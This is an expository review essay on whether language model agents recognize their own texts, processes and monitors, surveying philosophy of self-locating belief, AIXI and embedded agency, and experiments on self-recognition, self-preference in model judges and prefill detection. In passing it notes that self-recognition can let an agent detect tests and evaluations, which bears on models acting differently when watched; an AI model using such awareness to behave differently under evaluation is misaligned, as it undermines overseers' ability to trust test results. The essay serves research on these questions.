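# Whether language model agents recognize their own outputs, files, machines and monitors

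## What it means for an agent to recognize itself

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Software around the model, called the scaffold, builds a prompt, the model writes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and puts the result into the next prompt. Self-recognition means correctly identifying something as produced by, or part of, the agent itself. That might be a paragraph it wrote an hour ago, a log file, the computer it runs on, or a program that reads its output and flags problems. An agent that lacks this ability can damage the systems it runs on or mistake a forged message for its own. But self-recognition may also let an agent detect tests that work only if it is unaware of them. Researchers have to distinguish between whether the agent can recognize itself, whether it says so, and whether it then acts differently.

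The classic example of failing to recognize oneself comes from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but he never caught up. Then he realized that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

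No name or description can replace the "I". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped Perry only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. Perry adds a variant with mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He sees his own reflection, takes it for the other shopper and thinks, truly, "he is making a mess". He has picked out the right man but doesn't realize that it is himself, so he pushes his cart faster instead of stopping.

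A software agent can be in the same position. Suppose its task is to find out what is filling up a disk. It finds the process responsible and accurately reports the start time, owner and launch command, without realizing that it is running in that process. More facts about the process would not help it realize this.

David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every fact about the world, they must lack some other kind of knowledge. Lewis concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. That property may be just living in a certain kind of world, or it may be one that other inhabitants of the same world lack, such as throwing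 manna. Beliefs of the second kind are self-locating. The content of a self-locating belief is a set of (world, time, individual) triples, while an ordinary belief needs only a set of worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) relays a comparison in which the gods have a perfect map but do not know where to put the "you are here" arrow.

Some philosophers doubt that any of this is special to the self. They see it as another instance of a familiar puzzle, in which a person knows one thing under two names without knowing that both names refer to it. Perry stood by his claim in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). The dispute matters less for experiments on agents than it might seem, because both sides have to explain the same change in behavior, and experimenters mostly observe behavior.

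### Agents inside the world they reason about

Theorists of artificial intelligence ran into the problem when they tried to define an ideal agent. The standard attempt is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment ν. It gives each a starting weight, typically 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces ν, so simpler environments count for more. As observations come in, AIXI shifts its weights toward the environments that predicted them, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward.

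AIXI's model of the world does not include AIXI itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. AIXI is also uncomputable, so a world containing it is not among the computable worlds it considers.

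*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts this gamer, named Alexei, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Emmy is an embedded agent. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. A language model agent is clearly embedded too, since its files sit on a disk it can write to, next to everyone else's.

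An Alexei in Emmy's position faces the anvil problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry *Anvil Problem*, predicted that AIXI and its computable variant AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". AIXI's calculation assumes that it will keep choosing the best action up to its time horizon, whatever happens to the computer it runs on. The closest practical examples are language model agents that end their own process.

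*The Problem with AIXI* argues that better sensors would not solve this problem, even if a scanner reported the states of the machine's own transistors. As in Perry's mirror example, the paper argues, an agent of this design could have a detailed and accurate model of its hardware and still miss what damage to that hardware would mean for it.

A different repair looks more promising. At each step, the agent recomputes the actions it would have chosen so far and also observes the actions that actually took place. When engineers tamper gently with its hardware, the two stop matching and its rewards fall. The agent can learn from this that interference with that hardware reduces its control, so it may keep anvils away without representing the hardware as itself. An agent's careful treatment of its own hardware is therefore weak evidence of self-recognition.

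Including the agent's actions in its world model doesn't settle the matter either. Wyeth and Hutter analyze a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations as one joint sequence. They test it in a very simple environment that returns each action as the next observation. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability this version assigns to the true observations goes to zero. It does learn any deterministic computable environment if its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The failure also depends on an adversary choosing the actions, and the agent's own choices might never produce such a sequence. A language model is closer to this joint version than to the original AIXI, because its own words and everyone else's arrive in a single stream of tokens, and it is trained to predict text regardless of who wrote it.

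Copies make the problem harder still. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that once the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment falls outside the class that the first one considers, so theorems that assume otherwise no longer apply. This is a thought experiment for AIXI, but language models normally run as multiple copies.

### What "I" could pick out

A language model agent has more parts than a shopper has, and they come apart more easily:

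- the weights, the file of numbers that training produced;
- the running process, possibly spread over many machines, that computes with those weights;
- the context window, the text that the model can read at this moment;
- the scaffold, with its settings and its loop;
- memory files, logs and other records that outlast a conversation;
- tools and accounts, through which the agent acts;
- the host machine.

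Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, explain why it is hard to say where one language model agent ends and another begins. The model keeps no record between calls, so any continuity the agent has comes from text that the scaffold or the user feeds back in. If someone trims or rewrites that text, earlier decisions can disappear or be reversed. Several agents can also run on one model at the same time.

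*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Murray Shanahan, 2025) considers several things the word "I" could refer to when a model writes it. It could be the underlying model, an abstract object made up of architecture and weights. It could also be the process generating the text. Since one process may serve many users at once, that could mean all the concurrent instances or just the one answering this user. A third candidate is the model together with the state of a single conversation, which starts with the first message and lies dormant between turns.

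Each reading fits some ordinary sentences. If a chatbot says "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", the "I" must refer to something beyond the conversation, because the conversation won't change the model's weights before it ends. If a user complains that the chatbot said something different in another window, and the chatbot denies having said it, the denial makes sense only if "I" means this conversation. Shanahan thinks that nobody has to choose one reading, and that speakers may switch between them. That seems right for conversation, but an experimenter has to choose, because "did you write this?" has no correct answer until somebody specifies what "you" covers.

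A text could be a model's own in at least three senses: kind (any copy of the model wrote it), instance (this particular conversation or process wrote it), and role (it appears in the assistant's turn, the part of a transcript reserved for the model). Even an ordinary text can be the model's own in one sense but not another.

| Text | Same kind | Same instance | Assistant's role |
|---|---|---|---|
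| A reply the model wrote earlier in this conversation | yes | yes | yes |
| That reply, quoted back by the user | yes | yes | no |
| An essay that a copy wrote yesterday, pasted in by the user | yes | no | no |
| A sentence that a person wrote into the model's turn (a prefill) | no | no | yes |

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) place the same text in an assistant message, a user message or a system message (the slot for standing instructions), changing only the label. The model need not have written the text. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal representations separated the assistant version from the other two. Only seven of those 13 models, and none of the other 12, could also report which messages were their own when asked. An internal distinction between "mine" and "theirs" therefore seems necessary for a model to report which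 messages are its own, but it is not sufficient.

The same experiment also tested behavior. In a number-guessing game, a message states that its writer sets the number. If the message appears in the model's own turn, the model should reply "Go ahead". If it appears in the user's turn, the model should guess. Nobody asks the model who wrote the message. In every pairing of model and prompt where the game worked without edits, at least one edit to the internal mark shifted the model's role in the direction Li and colleagues had predicted.

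### Clues and internal signals

An agent that identifies a text as its own may have inferred this from evidence such as a familiar style, the model's name on the file, or a timestamp that fits. Another model or a person could reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Alternatively, the agent may have used information that only it has, such as a trace of the computation that produced the text.

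Philosophers draw a related distinction for people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone in a tangle of bodies sees a broken arm and concludes "I have a broken arm", but the arm may be someone else's. Someone who feels a pain and concludes "I am in pain" cannot make that mistake, because there is no question of whose pain it is.

There is no such guarantee for language models, even when the signal is internal. Li and colleagues copied a few coordinates per layer from the assistant version of a message into the user version, and the models became more likely to claim the user's message as their own. This happened in all seven configurations they edited, though in the weakest the edit closed only 9% of the gap. The reverse edit made the models deny writing their own messages. But the internal signal records the role label, which anyone who reads the raw prompt can see,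 so relying on it isn't enough to show private access. To show that, an experimenter has to show that the model does better than an equally capable outsider given the same text.

That comparison is also the usual test for introspection, which an older division of self-awareness in language models lists alongside self-knowledge and self-location. A model has self-knowledge if it knows facts about the model with its name, such as its developer, architecture and training, which a quiz can measure. Introspection means getting some facts about oneself directly instead of inferring them. To test for it, researchers can take two models with similar abilities and training data, and ask each which questions it will get right and which the other will. If a model predicts its own results better than it predicts the other's, and better than the other predicts them, it probably has some direct access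 to facts about itself.

Self-location connects what a model knows about itself to how it acts. A model that has read "model A should answer this prompt with a certain word" might store that as one more fact about the world. If it is model A and it self-locates, it will give the word when it gets the prompt. A system with the other two abilities but not this one could describe itself in detail and even predict its own inner states, but it would treat all of this as information about some model, like one of Lewis's gods. *Embedded Agency* sketches the same structure for an ideal reasoner, with a "bridging hypothesis" that connects knowledge from introspection to hypotheses about the universe, though Demski and Garrabrant are not sure it is the right structure. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is also largely a matter of self-location.

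### How to score recognition

Most experiments amount to showing a model a mix of its own and foreign texts and asking whether each one is its own. The obvious score, the share of correct answers, depends on the proportion of foreign texts. In a test like that of Li and colleagues, where two out of three placements are foreign, a model that always answers "not mine" is right two thirds of the time without recognizing anything.

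Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging two success rates, one for the foreign texts and one for the model's own. The model that always answers "not mine" gets 100% on the foreign texts and 0% on its own, so it scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. A model that always answers "mine" also scores 50%, and one that flips a coin scores 50% on average. A model that flags 35% of foreign texts as foreign and never flags its own scores (35% + 100%) / 2 = 67.5%, which is well above chance, although it misses almost two thirds of the foreign texts.

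Averaging a model's accuracy on its own texts and on foreign texts hides which mistakes it makes. A cautious model that flags 35% of foreign texts and none of its own texts scores (35% + 100%) / 2 = 67.5%. A model that flags every foreign text and also 65% of its own texts gets the same score, (100% + 35%) / 2 = 67.5%. The two can be distinguished by their false positive rates, which measure how often a model answers "yes" when the truth is "no", but only if we know which answer counts as "yes". If "yes" means "foreign", the cautious model has a false positive rate of 0%. If "yes" means "mine", the same answers give it a false positive rate of 65%, because it accepts 65% of the foreign texts as its own.

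Li and colleagues' results can be converted to balanced accuracy by counting "mine" as the "yes" answer. One of their best models, Qwen3.8-27B, gives "you" a probability of 0.77 when asked who wrote its own messages and at most 0.07 when asked about anyone else's. Treating these probabilities as rates gives a balanced accuracy of at least (77% + 93%) / 2 = 85%. The eight models that can reason before answering but lack the internal mark claim at most 8% of their own messages, and this rate is at most three percentage points higher than their rate for other people's messages. Their balanced accuracy is therefore at most 51.5%, even though they are nearly always right about messages they didn't write.

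## Telling its own writing from that of others

The simplest test of self-recognition is to show a model a finished text and ask whether the model wrote it. The model has no record of the conversation that produced the text, so it has to judge from the text alone. A text counts as the model's own if any copy of the model wrote it. In a paired test, the model sees one of its own texts and one by another author and picks its own, so guessing scores 50%. In a single-text test, it sees one text and answers yes or no.

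### Early successes and an objection

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that also came with human summaries. When each model had to pick out its own summary from a pair, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time against the other two models and the humans. GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its summaries from GPT-4's, and Llama 2 could tell its own only from human ones. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, though it denied writing almost every summary, including its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim every summary. After fine-tuning (further training) on pairs from only 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored above 90%.

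In a harder task from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark by Rudolf Laine and colleagues, a model continues the beginning of a human text and later has to tell its continuation from the real one. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) report in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* that several larger models managed this but Llama 2 did not.

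The main objection came the same year from Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They adapted the security questions that banks use to confirm a customer's identity. Ten models each wrote questions whose answers should help them recognize themselves, such as one asking for an entity of any kind with three unique powers. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker. Each model then had to pick its own answer out of two, three or five. Together, the models made more than 45,000 choices.

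Some models beat chance in every setting, but others scored well below it. A model that can't recognize its own answers should score 50% on pairs, so something else must have led the low scorers to pick other models' answers. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both mostly picked Opus's. The pattern hardly changed when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer was better instead of which one the model had written. They concluded that the models were picking the best answer regardless of who wrote it.

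A strong model that picks the best answer as its own will seem to recognize itself, because its own answer usually is the best. This could explain much of GPT-4's success with summaries. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, even though Llama 2 was the weaker writer.

### The authorship direction in Llama3-8b-Instruct

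Ackerman and Panickssery wanted to know whether models pass these tests by recognizing their own style or by using some shortcut. They compared the chat model Llama3-8b-Instruct with its base model, the same network before developers trained it to act as an assistant. If the chat model learned to recognize its own style during that training, the base model should fail the tests.

Ackerman and Panickssery used news summaries, answers based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations from the Situational Awareness Dataset. In paired tests the chat model did surprisingly well at first, but it relied partly on length, since its texts were longer than the human ones in three of the four collections. After they trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its writing from human writing, but mostly not from that of other chat models. The base model failed throughout. Before trimming, it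 also used length, but it attributed the longer texts to someone else. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore point out that the chat model's use of length may have reflected real knowledge of its own habits.

For single texts, the score is how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after one of its own texts than after a text from another source. Chance is 50%, and a general tendency to answer yes or no does not affect the score. The chat model had a limited ability to tell its own texts from human ones. It scored between 52% and 66% on the four collections, significantly above chance on three. The base model scored between 48% and 50%.

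They then looked for the source of the chat model's answers in its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, for which the model had judged both authors correctly. They averaged the activations for each group of texts and subtracted one average from the other. They also removed whatever reflected only a preference for outputting words like "A", "Yes" or "I". The result was a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that they could add to or subtract from the activations.

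When the researchers added the direction about halfway through the network, at a suitable strength, the model said it had written every text, including those written by others, and when they subtracted it, the model denied writing any of them. When asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the model normally guessed a journalist, but with the direction added it answered "I think that I wrote this!" It would even claim to be a humanoid robot made by Tesla.

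This shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses it. To test that, Ackerman and Panickssery removed the direction from the activations. The model then claimed to have written under 30% of the texts instead of about 50%, while its answers on unrelated tasks stayed the same. They also added the direction only while the model was reading a text, not while it was answering. This "coloring" could change which of two texts the model picked as its own, so the direction affects how the model reads a text as well as what it answers.

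The texts that activate the direction most are cheerful and conversational, and those that point the other way are rude or technical. The model seems to associate sounding like a helpful assistant with itself. That would explain why it had trouble with other chat models' texts, which also sound like a helpful assistant. But the connection is loose. On the continuation task, the correlation between how strongly the model's own texts activated the direction and how likely it was to claim them was only 0.11.

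### Differences that the answers do not show

A model's activations can differ between its own texts and those of others even when the model doesn't tell them apart in its answers. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognize their own writing when shown one text at a time. The three models, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, had about 8 billion parameters each. Their average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%, no better than guessing. Yet their activations at the last word of each text differed by author.

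Zhou and colleagues used this difference to correct the models' answers. From texts with known authors, they identified the activation directions most typical of a model's own texts and those most typical of texts by others. They assigned each new text to the group whose directions captured more of its activation, then edited the activation so that the model would give the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83% for the Qwen model, 66% for the Llama model and 88% for the DeepSeek model.

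They describe this as awakening an implicit awareness that the model fails to express. Without more evidence, I think that description gives the model too much credit, because a classifier built from labeled texts decides each answer and the model only supplies the features.

 Any detailed representation of a text carries traces of its style, and authors differ in style.

Results also depend on who wrote the other texts. For the Qwen model, the method reached 99.5% against human texts but only 66% against Llama's. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B's summaries only with human ones. They trained a simple linear classifier on the model's activations, and it ranked a random summary by the model above a random human one 99% of the time, even without the original article. This isn't evidence that the model has special access to its own writing, since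 another model's activations might separate the machine and human texts just as well.

### Ten models and a 90% baseline

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the most pessimistic results. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts, one at a time, and judged whether it had written each one. Since only a tenth of the texts were its own, a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, and none beat 90%.

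A model that scores below 90% may still have some ability to recognize its own writing. Suppose a model labels as its own 60 of the 100 texts it wrote and 270 of 900 texts by others. It is right about 60 + 630 = 690 texts, or 69%, and 82% of the texts it labels as its own are by others. But it applies that label to its own texts at twice the rate it does to others' texts, and its balanced accuracy is (60% + 70%) / 2 = 65%. The yes/no results are therefore consistent with a modest ability.

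DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM claimed to have written nearly half of them. In one case, GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". A model that reasons this way may have some evidence that a text is its own and still answer "no". Bai and colleagues raise the possibility that companies train their models not to recognize themselves, to avoid the appearance of self-consciousness.

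In a second task, the models chose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, and random guessing would be right 10% of the time. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often linked good writing to these families. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves.

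This task also requires a model to identify itself by name. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake entry because it had no information about such a release, and GLM, when asked who it was, answered Claude in half of the trials. But the other nine models always named their own family correctly, so the naming problem can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the results conflict

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tried to explain these disagreements by varying the test. They ran 21 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They presented the texts singly or in pairs, either in a user's message or in the assistant's own turns. For single texts they scored balanced accuracy, so guessing gets 50% in every version of the test.

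To measure the effect of quality, they used each model's rating on Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. When the pair appeared inside a user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points that the judging model was rated above the other author. When the other author was much stronger, models did worse than chance, as Davidson and colleagues had also found. Differences in rating explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy.

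The table gives St. Amand and colleagues' estimates of what remains when both authors have the same rating. The averages for the user's message cover more models than those for the assistant's turns.

| Judging model | Pair, user's message | Single text, user's message | Pair, assistant's turns | Single text, assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% | 72% | 52% |
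| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 52% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% | 51% | 51% |
| Average | 60% | 54% | 60% | 52% |

Some recognition therefore remains, but how much depends on the model and the test. Qwen appears good at recognizing its own writing when tested on pairs of texts, but unable to do so when tested on single texts. Pairs give a model more text and let it compare styles directly. The estimates may still partly reflect other shortcuts, since St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or for whether an answer was correct.

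The stated odds probably matter too. St. Amand and colleagues told the models that half of the single texts were their own, while in the test by Bai and colleagues only one text in ten was. A model that used that one-in-ten rate and weighed the evidence correctly would call a text its own only if the text's features were at least nine times as likely in its own writing as in the other models' writing. With even odds, any evidence in favor would be enough, so answering "no" most of the time can be a sign of failure there but reasonable in the test by Bai and colleagues.

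Experimenters also have to decide whose writing counts as the model's own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on one-sentence news summaries, with about 30 in each condition. The model answered "me" with probability 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries, about the same for its base model's, and almost zero for human ones. G. then told the same model to write as various characters. In its normal role, it claimed the librarian's summaries with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05, although the same weights had produced both. When it played a character, it usually claimed that character's texts. It seems to recognize the voice of its current role. Its claims also track how uncertain its next-word predictions are as it reads.

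### The newest models

Models can now guess who wrote a text more easily than they could in 2025. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies. They asked frontier models to name the developer of the model that wrote each text, without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were both right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies, accuracy was at most 35%.

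A Claude model that knows who developed it could use this skill to work out that a text probably came from its own family. It would be inferring this from clues, as an outsider would, and Google's model does equally well on the same mix of texts. The frontier models usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's, so a Claude model relying on style would probably attribute many of them to its own family. Identifying the developer also does not show which of its models wrote the text.

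### Preferring its own writing

Developers often use language models as judges to compare or grade models' answers. These judges tend to favor their own answers, which is called self-preference. If they do so because they recognize their own writing, recognition affects how they judge even when nobody asks them who wrote the answers.

Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a fine-tuned model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. In another experiment, they labeled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labeled as their own, even when the label was false. There was no clear effect on the other collection or for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues did not consider it proven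 that self-recognition causes the preference.

Self-preference may have other explanations. A judge's own answer may be better, or just more familiar to it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, who argued that judges favor text they find more predictable. A judge that is unsure which answer is right may also pick its own by chance.

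Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this last possibility. They took questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it anyway. Then they replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. On a set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own worse answer 39% of the time, but only 7 percentage points of that were specific to its own answers. For Gemma 2 9B the figures were 44% and 23 points. When they repeated earlier experiments with this control, about half of the results stayed statistically significant.

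St. Amand and colleagues tested the causal link more directly by training models to claim texts as their own, including texts they had not written. After GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, learned to claim texts by Qwen 3.0 30B, it ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher when judging. When they trained it to claim its own texts instead, it ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher. Qwen also shifted toward whichever texts it had learned to claim, though less when they were another model's. Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained only to claim its own texts, ranked them lower afterward in five of seven versions of the training. Learning to claim a text can therefore make a model favor it as a judge, even when the claim is false, but this does not happen in every model.

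## How a model reacts to its own words as it writes

A model that is still writing, unlike one judging a finished text, keeps adding to the text it reads. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model reads all the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token and adds it to the text. If the probabilities depend on whether the model or someone else wrote the earlier words, the model is reacting to who wrote them, even if nobody asks about authorship and the model never mentions it.

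G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this kind of reaction, which they had reason to expect in chat models. During training, a base model's predictions never affect what it reads next, but a chat model writes replies, so it could benefit from noticing when it is reading its own words. G. and Lindsey call text that the model itself is generating on-policy, and all other text off-policy.

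### Less uncertainty on its own text

They measured the model's uncertainty about the next token as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a token and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model is split 50/50 between two tokens, H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = 0.69 nats. If it gives one token 99% and the other 1%, H is about 0.06 nats.

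Across several model families and sizes, next-token entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had generated itself (on-policy) than on other text (off-policy). For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. But these texts differ in much more than who wrote them, since web pages have no chat format and are far more varied than a chatbot's replies.

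A closer comparison used five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All five answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", and each model then read all the answers, placed in its own turn of the conversation. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This can't be explained by one model's answers, such as Llama's, being easier to predict, because all five models should then have been least uncertain on that model's answers. The gap in entropy between a model's own answers and the others' was much smaller than the gap in the comparison with web pages. It was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

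Llama's base model showed no such gap. It read the same answers, though, which the chat models had written, so none of them were its own. OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters, allows a fairer test because its developers published a copy from each stage of training. G. and Lindsey had each copy read its own answers and those of the five chat models:

- The base model had no gap.
- After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, entropy was lower on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. In the user's turn or without a chat format, it was higher on its own text than on the others'.
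- After direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns to favor the better of two replies, entropy was lower on its own text in every format.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, widened the gap further.

Fine-tuning and DPO both use replies collected in advance, so the model can develop the effect without practicing on its own output. G. and Lindsey found this surprising.

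The effect also holds when the models play characters. Each of the five models was still least uncertain on its own text when they all wrote and read as pirates, and when they all did so as scientists. G. and Lindsey then varied Llama's writing and reading roles separately. Entropy was lower when the two roles matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. This fits the finding that Llama mostly claims texts as its own when they are in the voice of its current role.

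### From low surprise to low uncertainty

G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to surprise. The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1% has 4.6 nats. If the software draws tokens according to the model's probabilities, their average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities.

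The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. When the model generates a token to which it assigned a high probability, its activations encode the low surprise, and its next prediction becomes more confident. The token sampled from that prediction is then even less likely to be surprising. Text by another writer repeatedly interrupts this loop because it contains words to which the model assigned a low probability.

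To test the link between surprise and entropy, G. and Lindsey took a fixed beginning, added a single token, and measured the entropy before (H) and after (H′). They repeated this with tokens that ranged from the model's favorite to quite unlikely ones. The relative change in entropy roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Here S is the surprise of the added token, and S − H is how far it exceeds the expected surprise. The slope a was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. The constant β was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in a chat. When a token is exactly as surprising as expected, S − H is zero and only β remains, so in a chat entropy falls even without unusually low surprise. The chat format itself must therefore contribute to the fall.

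The base model also becomes more confident when its text is predictable. When G. and Lindsey set the software to favor likely tokens, the base model's entropy fell as the text grew longer. Training as an assistant seems to have strengthened a reaction the base model already had.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers averaged the chat model's activations over tokens with similar surprise to get a typical pattern for each level of surprise. Pushing the activations toward a low-surprise pattern lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing toward a high-surprise pattern raised it. The activations contained equally clear patterns for entropy itself, but pushing toward these had almost no effect. In a chat, using patterns for entropies from 0 to 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats. How the record of surprise changes later predictions remains unknown.

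### Its own text or just predictable text

A mechanism like this responds to how predictable a text is, and another writer's text can be more predictable to a model than its own. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. Its entropy is 0.33 nats, which is the average surprisal of the words it samples. If another writer always picks the likelier word, the surprisal is only −log 0.9 = 0.11 nats. By this measure, the other writer's text would look more like the model's own than text the model actually wrote.

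Low entropy plays a part in whether models claim a text as their own when asked, but finding the text predictable isn't enough. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had very low entropy on famous texts it had memorized, such as the Declaration of Independence, but almost never claimed to have written them. G. also pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with low entropy while it judged summaries. Pushing at every token made it claim nearly all the summaries, including those written by humans, but pushing only at the summary's tokens never made it claim a human-written one. Most of the effect came from the tokens before the summary, where the instructions are.

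A model would have to react differently to two texts it finds equally predictable, only one of which is its own, to show recognition and not just familiarity with likely text. The comparison of five models does not meet this standard, because nobody matched the answers for predictability. Another experiment by G. and Lindsey comes somewhat closer. They kept the chat format but replaced the assistant's turns with those of a much smaller Qwen model. The activation patterns for entropy and surprise then pointed in almost unrelated directions, which suggests that the model processes the two kinds of text differently. But a much smaller model writes differently, so style or quality could also explain the result.

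### Saying that someone else began the answer

Chat models often settle on a topic before they write their first word. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. The chat model repeatedly chose the same few topics, while the base model's topics varied much more.

The researchers then began the model's answer with a prefill such as "Haggis is", taken from the chat model's own reply to a request to describe haggis. On all eight topics, the rest of the chat model's answer had higher entropy when the prefill followed the open request than when it followed the request about that topic. The base model showed the opposite pattern. After the open request, the prefill was still in the chat model's own words but did not fit what it was about to say. Surprise could also explain the result,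 because an opening about haggis is less expected after an open request.

In the next experiment, Llama answered a request and then had to say whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. The instructions gave the probability of a prefill as 50%. G. and Lindsey focused on five topics on which short prefills reliably triggered detection. On those topics, Llama assigned "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Because of how the topics were chosen, the results don't show how often the model notices prefills in general.

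A model saves intermediate results for each token it reads and looks them up when it processes later tokens. To find out what the verdict depends on, G. and Lindsey replaced the saved results for the request "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis" and left the visible text unchanged. The probability of "prefilled" dropped below 0.01 on four of the five topics and to 0.16 on the other. On all eight topics tested in the reverse experiment, the edit made the model report a prefill that had never happened, for at least some timings of the edit.

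The edit worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyze it, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the edit into two parts. The part along the directions for entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. The stated verdict and the drop in entropy therefore rely on different mechanisms, and a model's predictions could react to a foreign text even if the model could not report it.

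The model's explanations are a poor guide to how it reaches its verdict. In one transcript, it justified "prefilled" by calling its first sentence "a bit more poetic than my usual tone", after the instructions had suggested looking for changes in style. But the edits reversed verdicts without changing a word of the answer.

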